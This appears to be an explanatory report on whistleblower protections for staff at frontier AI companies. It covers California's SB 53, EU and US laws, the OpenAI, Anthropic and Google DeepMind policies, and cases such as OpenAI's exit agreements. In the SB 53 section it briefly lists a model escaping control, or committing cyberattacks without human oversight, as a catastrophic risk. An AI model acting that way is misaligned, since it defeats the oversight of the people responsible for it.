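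An AI company could copy both the deadline and the separate recipient. Its promise of forgiveness would have to exclude anyone who had knowingly sold sensitive material, because a dishonest employee might otherwise sell a secret and then report it to escape punishment. But the exclusion would leave the people in the deepest trouble with the least reason to come forward.

### "My managers want me to approve something unsafe"

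A report of pressure from managers needs to go to someone those managers can't direct, such as a compliance officer who answers to the board, a committee of independent directors, or a regulator. The security team is a poor choice because it may report to the same executive. The reviewer needs protection for their job, pay and shares, and the right to withhold approval while someone looks into the complaint. Fear of retaliation is common even where a formal channel exists, as Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorised engineers found.

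OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in a survey that their whistleblowing policies cover pressure to compromise safety standards or suppress safety concerns. xAI selected only violations of the law from the list of options. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected the answers for its ratings of AI companies, and they appear in its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

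How a reviewer words a complaint can affect how OpenAI handles it. OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, but when someone escalates a "safety concern", the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. "I think this model is dangerous" may therefore lead to a conversation, while "my manager told me to skip a test that our policy requires" should lead to an investigation. OpenAI's policy also forbids retaliation against anyone who refuses to take part in misconduct.

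### What the law covers

| Law | Who | What they can report | To whom | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, with the state's general whistleblower law | Employees | Violations of law; also catastrophic risks, if managing critical safety risks is part of their job | Managers, internal investigators, the Attorney General, federal authorities | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees |
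| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help them | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Employer or authorities; the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief, under national law |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual, including contractors | Suspected violations of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; sealed court filings | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but none from dismissal |
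| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | Security lapses, violations and serious dangers involving AI | Congress, federal agencies, the employer | Reinstatement and double back pay |

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives the broadest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a danger even if no law has been broken, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it is specific and substantial and arises from a catastrophic risk. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, meeting this standard requires a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve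 help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

Other employees can report only violations of the law, but SB 53 created new legal requirements. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those incidents include a theft of model weights that causes injury or loss of property, so an employee who thinks the company has concealed such a theft may be able to report the concealment.

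A manager might tell an evaluator to sign off a model before a biological-weapons test has finished. If the developer's published framework requires that test, skipping it breaks the law, and any employee may report it to the Attorney General. If the framework promises testing only "where appropriate", the evaluator has to show reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophe could result. A developer can therefore narrow its staff's legal protection by writing a vaguer framework. Frameworks must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, so breaking a promise of two-person approval might be reportable too.

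The law, as FindLaw publishes it, requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask for an immediate court order. Once they show that the report contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. This demanding standard is probably the most useful part of the law for an employee. The state's own penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. LawAI expects a successful employee to receive damages as well, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New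 AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the unclear remedies will lead to long and expensive litigation.

SB 53 doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist, even in an emergency. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 with an anonymous reporting channel and a state hotline, while New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, says the Illinois act bars private lawsuits, so an employee would depend on the state's Attorney General to enforce it.

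### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU's 2019 directive protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors and suppliers. It also protects some public disclosures. OpenAI's policy summarises the conditions in an appendix for European staff, who may go public if they have already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if they reasonably believe that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

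In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the makers of general-purpose AI models, opened the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It accepts anonymous reports with documents attached, in any EU language, and has a secure inbox through which officials can ask questions without learning who the person is. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can all use it, as *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains. An insider could easily use the Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool* by mistake. That page is for the general public and requires a name and contact details.

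The tool offered secrecy without full legal protection for its first eight months. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the directive would protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably give little protection to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismissed them for using the tool.

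### Trade secrets and the federal bill

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Many employees think their confidentiality agreements bar them from showing a document to anyone. Employers are supposed to mention the exception in these agreements, and one that doesn't can't claim extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

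The exception also applies to contractors and consultants, which makes it the most useful American protection for an outside evaluator. But it covers only suspected violations of law, and it doesn't stop an employer from firing the person. It may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee who had taken documents from the office and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because nobody had yet established what he planned to do with them.

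The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps. It would protect staff who report security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, as well as violations of law and serious dangers to the public. A researcher who warned that one bribed colleague could copy the weights would be protected without having to claim that the theft could cause 50 deaths.

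Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill in a Senate committee in June 2026, more than a year after its introduction. The bill's supporters include 22 whistleblower and AI groups, but it was unlikely to pass soon, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI.

### Contractors and outside auditors

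The biggest gap in SB 53 is that it doesn't cover contractors. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but legislators removed them in the final amendment, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The same article says contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. They include many of the people who rate data or attack models to find weaknesses. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are employees, but few would want to risk their livelihood on that argument.

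SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators either, whether they report a danger or help a government investigation. That gap will matter more once the six companies in the White House accord have hired their auditors. California's general law may protect an auditor's employee from their own employer, but it doesn't stop the developer from refusing to renew the audit firm's contract. The companies could fix this without new legislation by writing into those contracts that the auditor may go to the board or a regulator and that the developer won't end the contract for doing so.

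Company policies partly fill this gap. OpenAI's policy covers anyone who provides services to the company, but OpenAI asks outsourced workers to report to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI staff or is an emergency. A data rater who saw a colleague photographing a screen would therefore tell the outsourcing firm first. That firm has a commercial reason to play the incident down, so it would be safer to tell both companies.

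### Three companies' policies

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | A full policy since October 2024, expanded in January 2026 | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since December 2025 | Google's code of conduct, but not the detailed policies |
| Who handles safety reports | Compliance team | Responsible scaling officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Channels named in Google's code |
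| Overall score, out of 10 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Investigations | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 6 | 10 | 9 |

The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rated each policy on 29 points drawn largely from international standards. The near-tie at the top is misleading because Google's score depends heavily on what the company told the institute about policies that outsiders can't read. For example, Google got full marks for protecting disclosures to the media when other channels fail, and Anthropic got none. Both companies had claimed full protection for this kind of outside disclosure in the 2025 survey, but Anthropic has since published a policy, so people can check its claim.

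Some individual scores also look wrong. The index gives OpenAI no credit for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes a hotline that lets staff exchange messages with the company without giving their names. The index gives OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for reports about senior executives. But *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit project based in Germany, found no commitment to one. That finding fits the policy better, since the policy says only that the company "may" notify the board's audit committee.

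AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company, and found that it significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 earlier recommendations. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two working days and give an update within 30. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, it may check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case. But OpenAI doesn't commit in the policy to the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. AIWI also found no right of appeal and no clear independence from the legal department and executives.

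Anthropic's policy is narrower. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected breaches of the company's safety commitments but leaves other misconduct to unpublished policies. It seems to let research partners and evaluators use the channel, which would help with the gap in SB 53. Its weakness is that reports go to responsible scaling officers, who help decide whether models are deployed, so an evaluator who feels pressed to approve a release may have to complain to someone with a stake in it. But Anthropic was the first of these companies to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing how well its system works.

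None of the three publishes regular figures on how many reports it receives, how they end or how often retaliation follows. Without those figures, a written policy is weak evidence of how reporting works in practice. The index found no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic. A former DeepMind engineer has claimed at a British tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

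### Is it safer to report inside or outside?

AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first, compared with 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. If both percentages described the same group, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the regulator, but the groups differ, so this is only a rough guide. A gap is to be expected, because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

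Internal reporting is often the quickest way to stop a bad release, because a regulator may need months to understand the problem. AIWI advises consulting an independent lawyer before reporting internally or to a regulator. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask outside technical experts questions without revealing confidential information. An evaluator who isn't sure whether a test result is alarming could use it to find out before accusing anyone.

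### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Companies often offer extra severance pay in exchange for silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take back vested equity (shares employees had already earned) from those who refused to sign. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain that the terms would have covered even criticism based on public facts.

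Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He risked about $2 million, 85% of his family's wealth, according to AIWI.

OpenAI apologised and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, though Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained similar terms. OpenAI removed the clauses and released former staff from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Anthropic dropped similar terms from its standard agreements that summer.

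In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI's risks. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and independent experts. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements could require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports. There is no public record of what the SEC decided.

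The agreements added no security beyond what an ordinary confidentiality clause provides, because a promise not to criticise the company protects its reputation rather than secrets such as training methods. That promise can also leave an unhappy former employee with few people to complain to except those who want the company's secrets.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company accused him of leaking.

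Aschenbrenner gave his side in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign states from stealing its weights and algorithmic secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, which displeased the company's leaders, and he received a formal warning. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI. He had checked it for anything sensitive and then sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at OpenAI. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again.

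OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

In both accounts, he shared a document outside the company, and no court has examined the rest. A company can have a valid rule against sharing documents and still enforce it more harshly against a critic. The best evidence of that would be how OpenAI had treated other researchers who sent similar drafts to outsiders, and only OpenAI has those records. SB 53's burden of proof, which didn't exist in 2024, would help the employee in a dispute like this because the company would have to produce that comparison to win. But the employee would first have to show that the memo was a protected report. A general complaint about weak security might not qualify under SB 53, but it probably would under the federal bill.

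### When a whistleblower looks like a thief

Someone gathering evidence for a regulator may download documents they don't usually open, copy them to a personal device and resign soon afterwards. A recruited insider may do the same, and monitoring software can't distinguish between them. Unique markers that trace a leaked file to a spy will also trace it to a whistleblower. Even a report without documents can reveal who wrote it. If 40 people know about a failed test, but the report describes a meeting that only four of them attended, the company has four suspects. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid companies from trying to identify people who report anonymously.

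OpenAI promises that it can't access the data that would identify users of its anonymous hotline, but a company laptop may still record a visit to the hotline's page. Staff would be wise to use their own device, away from the office network. OpenAI's policy also lists both retaliation and leaks to the media as misconduct, and the company's security staff may lead investigations. The same investigator could therefore handle a critic's complaint and a manager's accusation that the critic leaked information.

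Companies have a serious objection that a recruited insider can claim to be a whistleblower once caught, and that no company can let each employee decide which secrets to publish. If a newspaper describes a new training method, every rival and intelligence service can read it. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

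The argument is strong against publishing technical details, but much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator. Reporting that a company released a model before its safety test had finished would not help a competitor train a better one. A whistleblower rarely needs to hand over weights or a training recipe. The right-to-warn letter's signatories accepted much of this. They asked for freedom to go public only until an adequate anonymous process existed, and agreed that companies should be able to protect their trade secrets.

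### Channels that serve both aims

A company can protect its secrets and its critics better by separating the two jobs. An outside firm could run the hotline and hold the identities of people who use it, with reports going to independent directors. The rule that two people must approve a copy of the weights would work here too. A director and an outside lawyer should both have to agree before anyone can look up a reporter's identity or the security team can search its logs for a suspected whistleblower. An exception for imminent theft would be reasonable, as long as the directors reviewed each use of it afterwards.

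An employee could report evidence without taking it out of the company, by giving a document's title and date to an outside reviewer who already has access and can retrieve it. Anthropic has given METR's researchers employee-level access for safety reviews, so this seems technically feasible. Anyone caught copying files would then find it harder to claim that they had no other way to report a danger. The company would also have to stop people from deleting the document before the reviewer retrieves it.

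Reports involving the most sensitive secrets could go to a government official with a security clearance. American intelligence staff can already take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. This route can fail when the complaint concerns the people at the top. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, but the route still allowed it to reach Congress eventually without the whistleblower handing classified papers to a journalist.

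AI company staff have no equivalent. California's Attorney General can receive their reports, but LawAI says the state needs more expertise to assess them, and SB 53 doesn't guarantee confidentiality to people who use outside channels. The administration could well create a cleared recipient through its security partnerships with AI companies. But some employees won't trust an office that depends on the company's cooperation, or a government that is also the company's customer, so they would still need to be able to report to a state regulator or the EU's AI Office instead.

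Before a company dismisses someone who has raised a safety concern in the past year, an independent director could also review the decision and compare it with how the company treated others for the same offence. The security team could suspend the person's access to weights during the review, so a real thief would gain little from the delay beyond a few weeks' salary.
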